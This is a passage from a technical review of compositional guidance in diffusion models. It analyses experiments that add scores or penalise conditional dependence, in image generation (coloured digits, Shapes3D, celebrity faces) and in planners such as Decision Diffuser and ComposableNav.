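Soiffer and colleagues conjecture from these results that, in some realistic settings, no technique applied only at sampling time can efficiently produce the intended combination. The conjecture applies to ordinary diffusion models, which learn only the scores of the conditions in their training data. Those scores are the sampler's only information about the target, and training hardly constrains them where data are scarce.

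That reasoning is plausible but unproven. The theorems assume exact scores, and the experiments test one family of corrections on a few distributions. The network also extrapolated fairly well in one case, the factorized target outside the data, where the uncorrected distance of 0.39 is small compared with the target's standard deviation of 3.2. That distance fell with more training data, from 0.97 with 100 samples to 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.39 with 10,000.

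These tests also differ greatly from planning. The Gaussians and mixtures have two dimensions, whereas a plan with 56 time steps and ten state variables has 560. None of the tests requires one state to follow physically from another. A planner also carries out only the first part of each plan before replanning, and replanning could either correct a sampling error or repeat it at every step.

If the conjecture is right, the problem has to be fixed during training. Soiffer and colleagues propose architectures that represent objects or causes separately, and extra training that extends the scores from dense regions into sparse ones. Bradley's experiment with local scores supports the first idea, since redesigning the network let it place more objects without new images.

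## Image experiments with deliberately correlated labels

Whoever assembles an image dataset can decide how often two labels occur together, which is impossible with behaviour that someone has already recorded. *CoInD*, by three researchers at Michigan State University, uses this freedom to test added scores on handwritten digits in ten colours. Digit and colour form 100 combinations, and the researchers trained diffusion models on three versions of the data:

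- With uniform coverage, all 100 combinations occur equally often.
- With non-uniform coverage, all 100 occur, but each digit has two favoured colours. Each favoured colour accounts for about 25% of the digit's images and each of the other eight for about 6%.
- With partial coverage, each digit occurs only in its favoured colours (the 9 has just one), which leaves 19 combinations. Every digit and every colour still appears.

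The digit and its colour are both visible in a clean image, so the labels are practically independent given that image in all three versions. The versions differ only in how the labels correlate across the dataset.

### Conformity and dependence

The conformity score is the percentage of generated images in which a separate classifier detects every requested attribute. On real images, this classifier correctly identifies 98.9% of the digits and all of the colours. With partial coverage, the score is calculated only on the 81 combinations missing from training. A generator whose output did not depend on the request would score about 1%.

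To measure dependence, the researchers use the diffusion model itself as a classifier. They add noise to a real image, let the network predict that noise under each possible label, and assign more probability to labels that give smaller errors. Pairs of labels give a joint distribution $P=p_\theta(c_1,c_2\mid x)$, and single labels give a product $Q=p_\theta(c_1\mid x)\,p_\theta(c_2\mid x)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two:

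$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities. The result is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are equal. The measure uses noise levels between 300 and 600 out of 1,000, so it reflects dependence at intermediate noise, mixed with any errors the network makes. Some of the reported values exceed one bit, the maximum for a true Jensen-Shannon divergence, so they must be on another scale and support only rough comparisons.

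| Measure | Uniform coverage | Non-uniform coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint conditioning (% correct) | 99.98 | 99.98 | 33.14 |
| Added scores (% correct) | 98.15 | 86.10 | 7.40 |
| Measured dependence | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.75 |

Joint conditioning is almost perfect as long as every combination occurs in training, even if unevenly. Adding scores from the same networks does about 2 points worse with uniform coverage and 14 points worse with non-uniform coverage. With partial coverage, both methods fail on most images. Bayes' rule doesn't define an answer for a combination without training images, so the partial-coverage results measure how the network extrapolates.

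The partial setting is about as hard as such a test can be, because its 19 combinations of digit and colour are the fewest that could reveal the separate effect of every attribute value. *Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (Morshed and Boddeti, 2026) gives this minimum as one, plus the number of values minus one for each attribute. For ten digits and ten colours, that is $1+9+9=19$.

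More images of the same 19 combinations would probably help little. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of images, models generated unseen combinations better if the training set covered more distinct combinations. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more combinations were held out, and that extra data brought limited gains.

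### What a single condition inherits

Suppose a user requests a 4 and leaves the colour open. The model has learned the distribution of the 4s it saw, which averages over colours in their training proportions:

$$q(x\mid c_1)=\sum_{c_2} q(x\mid c_1,c_2)\,q(c_2\mid c_1).$$

With non-uniform coverage, half of the generated 4s should therefore have one of the two favoured colours, although the user asked for neither.

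The researchers measured the variety of colours among generated 4s by their entropy, which would be 3.32 bits if all ten colours were equally common. The training proportions have an entropy of 3.0 bits, but the ordinary model's 4s had only 1.71 bits, so the model exaggerated the correlation in its training data. A guidance weight above one could cause this, because the colour in a noisy image is evidence of the digit. Errors in the learned scores could also contribute.

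When the training data cover only some combinations of attributes, a model can learn that one attribute always comes with another. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, removed blonde women from a set of celebrity photographs, so every blond person left was a man. When they tried to generate blonde women by adding the scores for the two attributes, some of the faces had beards.

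### Why the proportions cancel in an AND request

*CoInD* argues that adding scores fails because the model learns each single-condition distribution in the training proportions, which differ from the proportions when digit and colour vary independently. It concludes that any method built on these distributions will fail, but that does not follow for an AND request whose combination occurs in training.

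Consider the composed density at zero noise, $q(x\mid c_1)\,q(x\mid c_2)/q(x)$. An image with the wrong digit or the wrong colour has zero density under one of the conditions, so it drops out. For an image with both requested attributes, each factor equals $q(x\mid c_1,c_2)$ times a proportion:

$$\frac{q(x\mid c_1)\,q(x\mid c_2)}{q(x)}
= q(x\mid c_1,c_2)\,\frac{q(c_2\mid c_1)\,q(c_1\mid c_2)}{q(c_1,c_2)}
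= q(x\mid c_1,c_2)\,\frac{q(c_1,c_2)}{q(c_1)\,q(c_2)} .$$

The last fraction is about 2.5 for a favoured pair and 0.6 for a rare one. It is the same for every image of a given pair, so rescaling removes it and leaves exactly $q(x\mid c_1,c_2)$. With exact labels and scores, the composed density at zero noise would also be 100% correct under non-uniform coverage.

The fall to 86.10% must therefore come from estimation error or from dependence at intermediate noise levels that the last denoising steps do not correct. With the colours numbered 0 to 9, a 4 has favoured colours 4 and 5. If the request is for a 4 in colour 8, the combined score at very high noise points towards the average for "digit 4" plus the average for "colour 8" minus the overall average. The share of colour 8 in this target is $0.06+1-0.10=0.96$, close to the correct value of 1. But colours 4 and 5 each have a share of $0.25+0-0.10=0.15$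 instead of zero, so the early steps mix in the digit's usual colours.

Estimation error is harder to rule out. Joint conditioning reaches 99.98% on the same data, so the network has learned what a 4 in colour 8 looks like. Its score estimates for "digit 4" alone could still be poor near such images, which make up only 6% of the 4s. Using an MCMC-corrected sampler with the same network would help to separate the causes, but *CoInD* does not include this test.

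Yang and Fukumizu used photographs to compare their hybrid guidance with a version that ignores dependence between the conditions. Both versions used the same trained networks. In one task, they filled in the centre of 2,000 photographs, given the visible border and the object's category. These conditions agree with each other, and both versions met them about equally well. In the other task, the conditions conflicted because the methods received a very coarse copy of a photograph of one object and the category of a different object. On 500 images, the version that accounts for dependence controlled the category much better. Ignoring dependence can thus do visible harm when the trained networks are the same, particularly when a request goes against the correlation in the data.

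Adding the guidance for separate conditions can still work when the conditions are strongly dependent. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) tested two constraints on small photographs, one on red pixels and one on low colour saturation. About a quarter of the training images meet each constraint, but only 1.28% meet both, compared with 6.69% if the constraints were independent. A separate network for each constraint estimated the chance that a noisy image would end up meeting it, and the sampler added the guidance from the two networks.

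| Guidance weight | Both met (%) | Red pixels (%) | Low saturation (%) | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 31.4 | 15.1 | 160.6 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 84.2 | 39.5 | 124.9 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 118.7 |
| 10 | 83.4 | 97.6 | 83.9 | 131.1 |

The success at high weights fits the cancellation argument, since both labels are exact functions of the image and the combination occurs in the data. But with exact scores and a perfect sampler, a weight of one would be enough to meet both constraints. This sampler met them in only 30.4% of images at a weight of two. Higher weights made up the difference, but increasing the weight from 5 to 10 also reduced image quality, although that comparison relies on only 140 real images. The paper cautions that one pair of constraints doesn't show that arbitrary constraints combine.

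### NOT requests

The training proportions do not cancel when a request leaves several combinations open. "A 4, but not green" allows nine colours, and the proportions still affect which one the model generates. If green is common among the 4s in the training data, the guidance for 4 also pulls towards green, which the user wants to exclude.

*CoInD* implements NOT by subtracting the guidance for the unwanted attribute. When the training data changed from uniform to non-uniform coverage, the share of correct images fell from 99.30% to 81.61% for requests that excluded colours, and from 81.64% to 70.44% for requests that excluded digits. Excluding digits was already difficult with uniform data, so correlation explains only part of the errors. Subtraction also only approximates the exact NOT rule. When the paper rewrites "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)" and applies the approximation twice,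 it gets the same product of densities that it uses for "A and B".

### Penalising the gap during training

The researchers' remedy is to train the network so that adding scores gives the same answer as joint conditioning. They start from the distance between the true distribution for a pair of labels and the composition of the learned single-condition distributions. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the distance between the true and learned distributions for the pair plus the distance between that learned distribution and the composition. An earlier theorem bounds each of these two distances by a constant times the root mean squared difference between the corresponding scores.

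Bounding the distance from true to learned gives the ordinary training loss. Bounding the distance from learned to composed gives a new one:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CI}}=\mathbb E\,\big\|s(x_k,c_1,c_2)-s(x_k,c_1)-s(x_k,c_2)+s(x_k,\varnothing)\big\|^2 .$$

The expression inside the norm is the network's interaction term. Training minimises $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{score}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CI}}$, without the square roots, because they made the gradients unstable. If there are more than two attributes, the penalty applies to one random pair at a time, so it always needs four network evaluations. Pairwise independence does not generally guarantee that all the attributes are jointly independent.

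No network can fully minimize both losses when the labels are correlated. The ordinary loss pulls $s(x_k,c_1)$ towards the score of the training images labelled $c_1$, and those scores have a non-zero interaction term at intermediate noise. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore sets a compromise between the two losses. If $\lambda$ is too large, the network's output stops depending on its labels, which makes all four scores equal and the penalty zero. On digits with partial coverage, conformity accordingly rose and then fell as $\lambda$ increased. The researchers suggest choosing $\lambda$ so that the two losses contribute about equally.

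An example in the plane shows how the penalty can fill in a missing combination. Each label is $-1$ or $+1$, and the data form a small Gaussian cluster around the point $(c_1,c_2)$. The training set lacks the cluster at $(1,1)$. Every training point whose first label is $+1$ therefore lies near $(1,-1)$, and every point whose second label is $+1$ lies near $(-1,1)$. Added scores put the samples between those two clusters. If the penalty is zero on the three observed pairs, however, the sum of the single-condition scores must satisfy

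$$s(+)+s(+)-s(\varnothing)=s(+,-)+s(-,+)-s(-,-),$$

where the two terms $s(+)$ refer to the first and the second label respectively. The right-hand side is the score of a cluster centred at $(1,-1)+(-1,1)-(-1,-1)=(1,1)$, which is the missing one.

The table gives the results on digits, including a baseline that trains a separate network for each attribute.

| Coverage | Method | AND (%) | NOT colour (%) | NOT digit (%) | Measured dependence |
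|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Separate networks | 96.40 | 92.56 | 83.67 | – |
| Uniform | One network | 98.15 | 99.30 | 81.64 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | One network with penalty | 99.99 | 99.33 | 89.60 | 0.10 |
| Non-uniform | Separate networks | 82.61 | 65.16 | 69.51 | – |
| Non-uniform | One network | 86.10 | 81.61 | 70.44 | 0.30 |
| Non-uniform | One network with penalty | 99.95 | 92.41 | 84.98 | 0.15 |
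| Partial | Separate networks | 10.85 | 9.03 | 28.24 | – |
| Partial | One network | 7.40 | 5.09 | 33.86 | 2.75 |
| Partial | One network with penalty | 52.38 | 53.28 | 52.59 | 1.17 |

The penalty repairs AND almost completely under non-uniform coverage and raises the entropy of the colours of generated 4s from 1.71 to 2.63 bits. These results do not establish which error it repaired, because it changes the scores at every noise level and may also steady them where data are scarce. For AND, it only brings added scores up to the 99.98% that joint conditioning reaches without it. With partial coverage, it also helps joint conditioning, raising its result from 33.14% to 68.82%. Added scores average 52.38%, but some unseen pairs are above 90% and others near zero.

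*CoInD* takes the negative correlation between measured dependence and conformity as evidence that dependence causes the failures. The correlation is weak evidence of cause, because both change when the training data become more skewed. One comparison in the paper's appendix is evidence against the causal claim. With partial coverage, a version of the penalty that keeps the square roots had slightly lower dependence than the version without them (1.11 against 1.17), but it produced less than half as many correct AND images (23.44%).

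The penalty also needs examples with both labels, because it compares the joint score with the single-label scores. Decision Diffuser's constraint data could not provide such examples, since each trajectory has only one label.

### Shapes and faces

Shapes3D is a collection of rendered scenes with six attributes: floor colour, wall colour, and the object's colour, size, shape and orientation. An AND request specifies all six. In the partial version, the training data contain only one corner of the attribute grid and the combinations that differ from it in a single attribute.

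| Method | Uniform coverage (% correct) | Partial coverage (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Added scores, one network | 83.75 | 51.56 |
| Added scores, separate networks | 91.19 | 62.07 |
| Added scores with penalty | 95.31 | 91.10 |
| Joint conditioning | 100 | 95.88 |
| Joint conditioning with penalty | 100 | 99.57 |

Adding six scores loses 16 points even with uniform coverage, where the attributes are uncorrelated, so correlation in the dataset cannot explain that loss. Joint conditioning without the penalty also beats adding scores with the penalty in both columns, so a user who has jointly labelled data gains little here from adding scores, except the ability to use operators such as NOT in requests.

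The results on photographs of celebrities are less favourable. The researchers trained on every combination of gender and smile except smiling men, then tried to generate smiling men. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the generated images and real photographs of smiling men.

| Method | Correct (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Joint conditioning | 2.51 | 61.21 |
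| Joint conditioning with penalty | 8.63 | 43.97 |
| Added scores, one network | 10.55 | 95.41 |
| Added scores, separate networks | 24.20 | 80.40 |
| Added scores with penalty | 8.79 | 43.76 |

With joint conditioning, the penalty was better on both measures. With added scores, it gave by far the best image quality but the lowest conformity of the three methods, although the paper describes it as better on both measures there too. Some of the failures may be faint smiles that the classifier missed. When the researchers raised the weight on "smiling", the smiles widened and the classifier detected them more often, while the FID hardly changed. Without the penalty, a higher weight also added long hair and earrings, which the network had learned to associate with smiling.

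A fine-tuned version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion did better. With separate prompts for "smiling" and "male", the penalty raised conformity from 14.19% to 49.15%. Stable Diffusion's original training data almost certainly included smiling men, so the combination was new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

Hair colour was easier to control than smiles. When Gaudi and colleagues trained a model on images that included no blonde women, the penalty raised conformity from 41.33% to 85.43% and cut measured dependence from 1.68 to 0.36. Hair may be easier because it covers more of the picture than a smile does, but the two experiments also used different image sizes.

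Gaudi and colleagues then generated 20,000 faces, spread evenly over the four combinations, and trained a classifier on them to recognise blond hair. Its lowest accuracy on any group was 80.7%, compared with 55.8% for a classifier trained on images from the ordinary diffusion model and 73.3% for the best method that used real photographs. But its overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%, which they attribute to the conflict between independence and fidelity to the data.

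### Follow-up experiments in 2026

The closest work to a replication, by Morshed and Boddeti, comes from the same laboratory. They applied the penalty to flow matching, which learns a velocity instead of a score. The velocity is a linear function of the score, so both the sum and the penalty keep their form. They withheld half of the 100 digit-colour combinations and divided the images of the other half among ten machines that could not share data.

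Morshed and Boddeti tried the penalty with three existing training methods, each with the data divided evenly or unevenly among machines. For unseen combinations, it improved the FID in five of the six cases, for example from 25.19 to 16.38, and worsened it slightly in the sixth, from 17.98 to 18.84. For combinations seen in training, quality declined in all six. Independence on each machine does not guarantee independence in the pooled data, so they also developed a penalty that links the machines. The better version of this penalty lowered the FID for unseen combinations to 11.41 with an even division and to 9.29 with an uneven one.

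Alesiani and colleagues, an unrelated group, adopted the conformity score but did not vary how the labels co-occur. Plain added scores reached 80.4% conformity on coloured digits, well below the 98.15% that *CoInD* reports with uniform coverage, so the absolute numbers evidently depend on the model and setup. On celebrity faces, with hair colour and gender as the attributes, added scores satisfied 63% of AND requests. Pushing each condition away from its most likely wrong value raised conformity on digits slightly, to 83.6%.

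### When independence is the wrong goal

An ordinary model imitates the training distribution, whereas the penalty moves the model towards a distribution in which the attributes vary independently. *CoInD* and its companion paper consider only attributes that do not cause one another, and treat any correlation between them as an artefact of data collection. This assumption is safe for the colour of a digit, because the researchers coloured the digits themselves.

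Two requests made of a vehicle can be physically incompatible. A robot that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from a speed of 10 metres per second, and 2.5 metres from half that speed. Suppose its recorded runs carry the labels "travels at 10 metres per second" and "can stop within 3 metres". No amount of driving could produce a run with both labels. The penalty would still fill in the missing combination, as it did the cluster at $(1,1)$, because the calculation is the same whether a combination is missing by chance or because it is impossible. Real driving logs mix correlations that come from habit, such as drivers cutting close to a marked zone, with correlations that come from physics, such as braking distance increasing with speed.

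In one robot task, Morshed and Boddeti chose two conditions that are independent of each other, the quadrant where a simulated arm picks up a cube and the quadrant where it puts the cube down. The training data lacked diagonal moves, although the arm can perform them. With their linked penalty, the arm succeeded on 53 to 56% of those moves, compared with 9 to 40% for methods that applied the penalty on each machine separately.

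Morshed and Boddeti's results on chest X-rays are more doubtful. Fourteen disease labels allow 16,384 combinations, but no patient in the training data has more than nine of the diseases, and some diseases cause others. Morshed and Boddeti therefore kept only the 54 combinations that each make up at least 0.1% of the data. A classifier trained on their synthetic images recognised more of the real patients with a given combination. That measure does not count false alarms, which would rise if the generator combined diseases too often.

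Several other methods avoid assuming that the labels are independent. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) allows one attribute to influence the other and tries to isolate the effect of each on the image. This requires the recorded attributes to account for everything that biases the relation between the label and the image. *Decoupled Guidance* (2026), a method for placing a particular subject in new scenes, keeps the sum but takes the product of experts as its target, and treats the difference from the true joint distribution as an explicit error. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* decorrelates attributes at sampling time, so a user can switch the correction off when a correlation is real, which isn't possible with a network trained with the penalty.

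Forcing a model to treat coarse labels as independent also carries a technical risk. The label "digit 4", for instance, covers both open and closed 4s, and one shape might occur mainly in green. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) studied such hidden correlations in networks that learn to describe data rather than generate them. Making the description of one attribute independent of the other labels could degrade the description of a correlated attribute.

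### From image labels to decisions

These experiments are useful for work on planners mainly because they control the data. The digit experiments change the label proportions but keep the images of each combination the same, and a classifier can then check thousands of outputs against exact labels. This is rarely possible with recorded behaviour. Drivers who earn high returns also take different routes from other drivers, so reweighting their runs by label changes many other properties of the data.

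The digit and shape attributes do not constrain one another, so a 4 can have any colour. The parts of a plan do, because the speed at one step fixes the position at the next. Averaging two colours gives a third colour, but averaging two routes around a building may give a route through the wall. The digit conditions are also common in the data, whereas a planner conditioned on return is usually given the highest value, which has few examples.

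An image is evaluated as it is, but a robot has to execute a plan. A classifier can label a plan correct even though it fails when the robot follows it, and a plan can also contain an error that the robot corrects when it replans. The two measures used on faces, correctness and FID, would also differ in importance for planning. Realism matters in a photograph, so a method that produces few correct images but has a good FID may still be useful, whereas a realistic plan that violates a safety constraint is a failure.

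## Planner experiments with combined constraints and gaits

In 2022, Ajay and colleagues ran the first tests of adding scores in a planner. They trained Decision Diffuser on recordings that each carried a single label, then requested several labels at once. The labels specified stopping positions for a simulated robot, height orders for a set of blocks, and gaits for a four-legged robot.

### Circles and blocks

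The first task uses two circles, and the combined request is to stop in the ring between radius 0.7 and radius 1. The training set had 1,000 trajectories of up to 50 steps.

In the second task, a robot arm handles four blocks, and each constraint requires one named block to end up higher than another. The training set had 10,000 demonstrations, each labelled with one such constraint. The combined request specified the order of three blocks, such as A above B above C. The "stacking" version required a tower of all four blocks. The "rearrangement" version required one set of blocks to be above another, which may take two towers.

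| Task | One constraint (% success) | Several together (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Two circles | 100 | 91.3 |
| Blocks, stacking | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Blocks, rearrangement | 62.7 | 67.2 |

The standard error is 2.6 points for the combined circle request and 3.1 points for each block result.

With exact scores and a perfect sampler, the combined circle request would also succeed every time, because any stopping point outside the ring has zero density under one of the two conditions. Dependence at intermediate noise could explain the missing 8.7 points, but so could small errors in the learned scores, since the ring is only 0.3 wide and no point in it is more than 0.15 from an edge. A single constraint leaves far more room. Repeating the test with exact scores would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this.

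The labels in this task are not independent even given the clean trajectory, because a run in the ring is never labeled both "inside" and "outside". The planner still succeeds because the added-scores rule uses only the two separate densities, and both are positive in the ring.

In the block experiments, combining constraints did not lower the success rate, and the small increases are within the margin of error. If two constraints each succeeded 58% of the time and failed independently, both would hold only 34% of the time. Most failures therefore probably come from problems that would affect any request, such as a dropped block. Because the planner fails about 40% of the time with just one constraint, a modest loss from combining several would be hard to detect.

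The combined order was also less novel than it seems from the labels. Every demonstration builds a tower of four blocks, which fixes the order of all six pairs. If all 24 orders were equally common, A would be above B and B above C in a sixth of the towers. The demonstrations included the requested behaviour, but never with both labels attached. Rearrangement is the better test of novelty because the demonstrations contain no pairs of towers.

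The two constraints would also be correlated in these towers. A is above B in half of them and B is above C in half, so both would hold in a quarter of the towers if the constraints were independent, but both hold in only a sixth. A request for both therefore goes mildly against the correlation in the data. Measuring how much this affects the success rate would require a second dataset with a different correlation.

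Ajay and colleagues also tried a NOT request, "A above B, and not B above A", and showed the result only in videos. If A is above B, B cannot be above A, so a planner that ignored the NOT condition could still satisfy the request.

### Two gaits at once

Some conditions, such as bounding and pacing, cannot hold at the same moment. In a bound, the two front legs move together and the two hind legs move together, with the pairs half a cycle apart. In a pace, the two legs on each side move together. A robot doing both would need its left front leg to be in step with its left hind leg and also half a cycle apart from it.

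Ajay and colleagues collected 2,500 demonstrations of each gait, including the trot, and requested the gaits from the planner alone and in pairs. They trained a classifier on the same demonstrations to identify the gait at each time step from ten consecutive joint states. The table shows the share of time steps the classifier assigned to each gait over 1,000 trajectories per request.

| Request | Bound (%) | Pace (%) | Trot (%) |
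|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 98.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Pace | 0.9 | 97.7 | 1.4 |
| Bound and pace | 60.1 | 38.5 | 1.4 |

The running text of the paper swaps the two main shares for the combined request. The figures above follow the paper's own table.

Every demonstration contained one gait from start to finish, so a request for bounding alone meant bounding throughout. Given a request for both gaits, the robot bounded for a while and paced for a while, although neither label alone meant switching between gaits. The combined request also doesn't let the user control when the robot switches.

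The evidence that the robot switched gaits comes from the videos and from plots of individual trajectories, in which the classifier's predicted gait changes several times. The pooled shares don't establish this, because 600 trajectories of pure bounding and 385 of pure pacing would give nearly the same numbers. The classifier can also only output one of three gaits, so it would label a clumsy motion between two gaits as one of them.

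A single plan made with exact scores would more likely be a blend. Suppose that at some moment a joint is at $-1$ in every bound and at $+1$ in every pace, that the data contain equal numbers of each, and that the noise variance is $s$. The added scores are then

$$-\frac{1}{s}\Big(x+\tanh\frac{x}{s}\Big),$$

which is zero only at $x=0$. The sampler would move the joint to the midpoint, a position that belongs to neither gait.

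Replanning may explain why the real planner alternated between bounding and pacing. Decision Diffuser fixes the start of each plan to the last 20 observed states. If the robot is bounding in those states, the unconditional model already predicts more bounding, and the guidance for "bound" is close to zero. The guidance for "pace" is then the only strong push, and it moves the robot towards pacing. Once the robot paces, the guidance for "bound" becomes the strong push and moves it back. Nobody has tested this explanation, but shortening the history or executing a whole plan without replanning would do so.

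As a baseline, Ajay and colleagues gave the network a single label vector with ones in the positions of both gaits, and the network failed to produce any gait. This comparison justifies adding scores instead of giving the network an unfamiliar label, but it does not test joint conditioning.

For a robot that should change gait, it is simpler to switch the label at the right moment. In *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models*, O'Mahoney, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion policy on a million simulation steps each of walking and crawling, with no transitions between them. When the requested skill changed, the robot moved stably from one gait to the other, in simulation and on real hardware. The policy was also guided towards a target forward speed, which it continued to track during the switch. The network received the skill and the return together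 during training, so the method is joint conditioning, but the experiment suggests that a diffusion model can fill in a missing transition when the user requests only one skill at a time.

### Plans that contain unfamiliar steps

A combined plan can meet every condition and still fail when the robot follows it. The inverse dynamics model learned to predict actions from recorded pairs of consecutive states, so its training does not determine which actions it outputs for unfamiliar pairs.

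An example with a robot on a line shows why. Let the state be a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, let each step last one second, and let the action $a$ change the velocity, so that $v'=v+a$ and $p'=p+v'$. Two formulas recover the action from any recorded pair of states:

$$a=v'-v \qquad\text{and}\qquad a=(p'-p)-v .$$

Both formulas have zero error on the training data, so training cannot favour one over the other. Suppose the guidance for one condition shifts the planned positions and the guidance for another limits the velocities. The combined plan might go from $(p,v)=(0,1)$ to $(2,1)$, which no action can produce. The first formula gives an action of 0 and the second gives 1. A network that learned a mixture of the two could return any action in between, with no sign that the plan was impossible.

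None of the composition experiments measured how often this happens. In the block task, a separate feedback controller supplied the arm's actions, so it did not test the inverse dynamics model.

Diffusion models can also generate physically impossible steps when no conditions are combined. In *DDAT*, Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues attribute these steps to a conflict between the randomness of diffusion and the exact equations of a robot's motion. Their policies project each prediction onto trajectories that the robot's dynamics allow.

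*Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (2026) reports tests with twelve constraints, six from pillars in the environment and six from regions introduced only at test time. Projected Diffusion completed the task in 79% of runs but stayed safe in only 45%, so at least 34% of runs completed the task while breaking a constraint. The paper's own planner, GlobMP, completed the task in 97% of runs and stayed safe in 86.5%. Even when a plan met every constraint, errors in following it could carry the robot out of the permitted area.

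Checking a plan before execution catches only the failures visible in the plan, so whether the robot can carry it out still has to be tested. The planner in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) handles requests such as "visit A before B". It draws eight candidate plans at a time, keeps the one that satisfies the request by the widest margin, and draws again if even that one fails. The paper uses this check because related diffusion planners met such requests only 50 to 80% of the time.

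### Navigation with up to four specifications

The most informative later experiment is in *ComposableNav* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which reports success on single and combined requests side by side. A simulated robot must reach a goal among moving people while following one or more of six specifications: pass a person on the left, pass a person on the right, follow a person, yield to a person, walk through a region, or avoid a region.

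They trained a base planner on about two million collision-free trajectories. For each specification, they made a separate copy and fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning, using a simple program to evaluate the results. To combine specifications, they used the added-scores rule with every weight set to one. They averaged the copies' unconditional predictions because the copies no longer shared an unconditional model.

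The combined tests used 24 instructions, eight for each number of specifications, with 20 random scenes per instruction. A run succeeded if the robot followed the instruction, hit nobody and reached the goal.

| Specifications | Average success (%) | Range across requests (%) | Best other method, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8 | 99–100 | 75.8 |
| Two | 75.5 | 33–99 | 38.1 |
| Three | 58.6 | 0–93 | 10.6 |
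| Four | 34.9 | 0–71 | 8.1 |

The planner almost never fails on one specification, so this test can detect a loss that would not show up in the block task. If each of four specifications failed independently 1% of the time, the robot would succeed in 96% of runs, but it succeeded in only 34.9%. In most of the failed runs the robot did not follow the instruction, since it avoided collisions in 82.6% of the four-specification runs and reached the goal in 99%.

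The number of specifications explains only part of the decline. Among pairs, "walk through a region and yield" succeeded 99% of the time, and "pass one person on the left and another on the right" 33%. Among triples, "avoid a region, pass a person and follow a person" succeeded 93% of the time, and "avoid a region, walk through a region and yield" never succeeded.

Hu and colleagues suggest that summing the noise predictions may cause the decline, and they propose Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a remedy. This has some theoretical support, because each specification is a program that returns yes or no for a given trajectory and scene, so an accurate correction at each noise level should remove any error from dependence. However, they did not run the corrected sampler, and three other causes of the decline are plausible.

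Scenes with more specifications contain more people and regions, so they are harder for any planner. BehAV, the best of the other methods on single requests, plans over a cost map without a diffusion model, and its success rate still fell from 75.8% to 6.9%. At least some of the decline therefore may not involve scores.

Fine-tuning may also have narrowed what each copy generates. Reinforcement learning rewards any reliable way of passing on the left, so a copy may converge on one way and lose others that would suit a second specification. That would reduce the diversity that Ajay and colleagues ask for.

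Each copy was trained on scenes with only the people or regions relevant to its own specification. In a combined scene, the other specifications pull the noisy trajectory into places that were rare in that copy's training data, where its scores are less reliable. A single model trained on complete instructions and tested in the same scenes would give an upper limit for comparison.

### Conflicting guidance and other remedies

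Some later methods check for conflict during sampling. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, measure the angle between the guidance terms for different rewards. Their method adds the terms as usual when they agree, but when they conflict it relies more on a small network trained to predict the right guidance for the combined reward. They report that this raised planning success by 38.75% and robot manipulation success from 9% to 61%.

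Their target is the original distribution multiplied by the exponential of the summed rewards. The rewards therefore combine correctly on clean trajectories by definition, and the errors arise during denoising. For $G$ rewards, their upper bound on the error contains the term

$$G(G-1)\,\mu^2\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\phi_t\big]\,dt ,$$

where $\mu$ is the size of each guidance term and $\cos\phi_t$ is the average cosine of the angles between them.

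The angle is an imperfect warning sign because the bound can be large even when the sum is harmless. For example, Factorized Conditionals have perpendicular guidance terms, so $1-\cos\phi_t$ equals one, yet adding their exact scores introduces no error. The improvement in success is good evidence that the plain sum was at fault in these tasks, but it does not show that dependence between the conditions was the cause, because the extra network also corrects other approximations.

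A request can also conflict with the route a planner tends to produce without guidance. Jeon, Min and Park (2025) tested this with a maze task that required collecting a piece of gold on the way to the goal. The unguided planner tended to take the shortest path, which did not pass the gold. The best guidance weight depended on how far the gold was from that path, so no single setting suited every maze. The earlier Gaussian example also needed a higher weight when the request went against the correlation. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* first generates a varied set of trajectories and then refines branches of them, which helps when the planner's usual route is the wrong one.

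Another approach is to choose among finished plans without changing the scores. In *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters*, Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues (2025) plan footsteps for a simulated humanoid. For each kind of obstacle, a separate network estimates how long the humanoid will avoid failure if it follows a given plan. When there are several kinds of obstacle, they multiply the estimates and execute the plan with the highest product. On cylindrical obstacles with a radius of 1.5 metres, selection succeeded in 99% of trials, compared with 63% for gradient guidance. Generating and evaluating 100 plans took 0.105 seconds, compared with 0.387 seconds for one guided plan.

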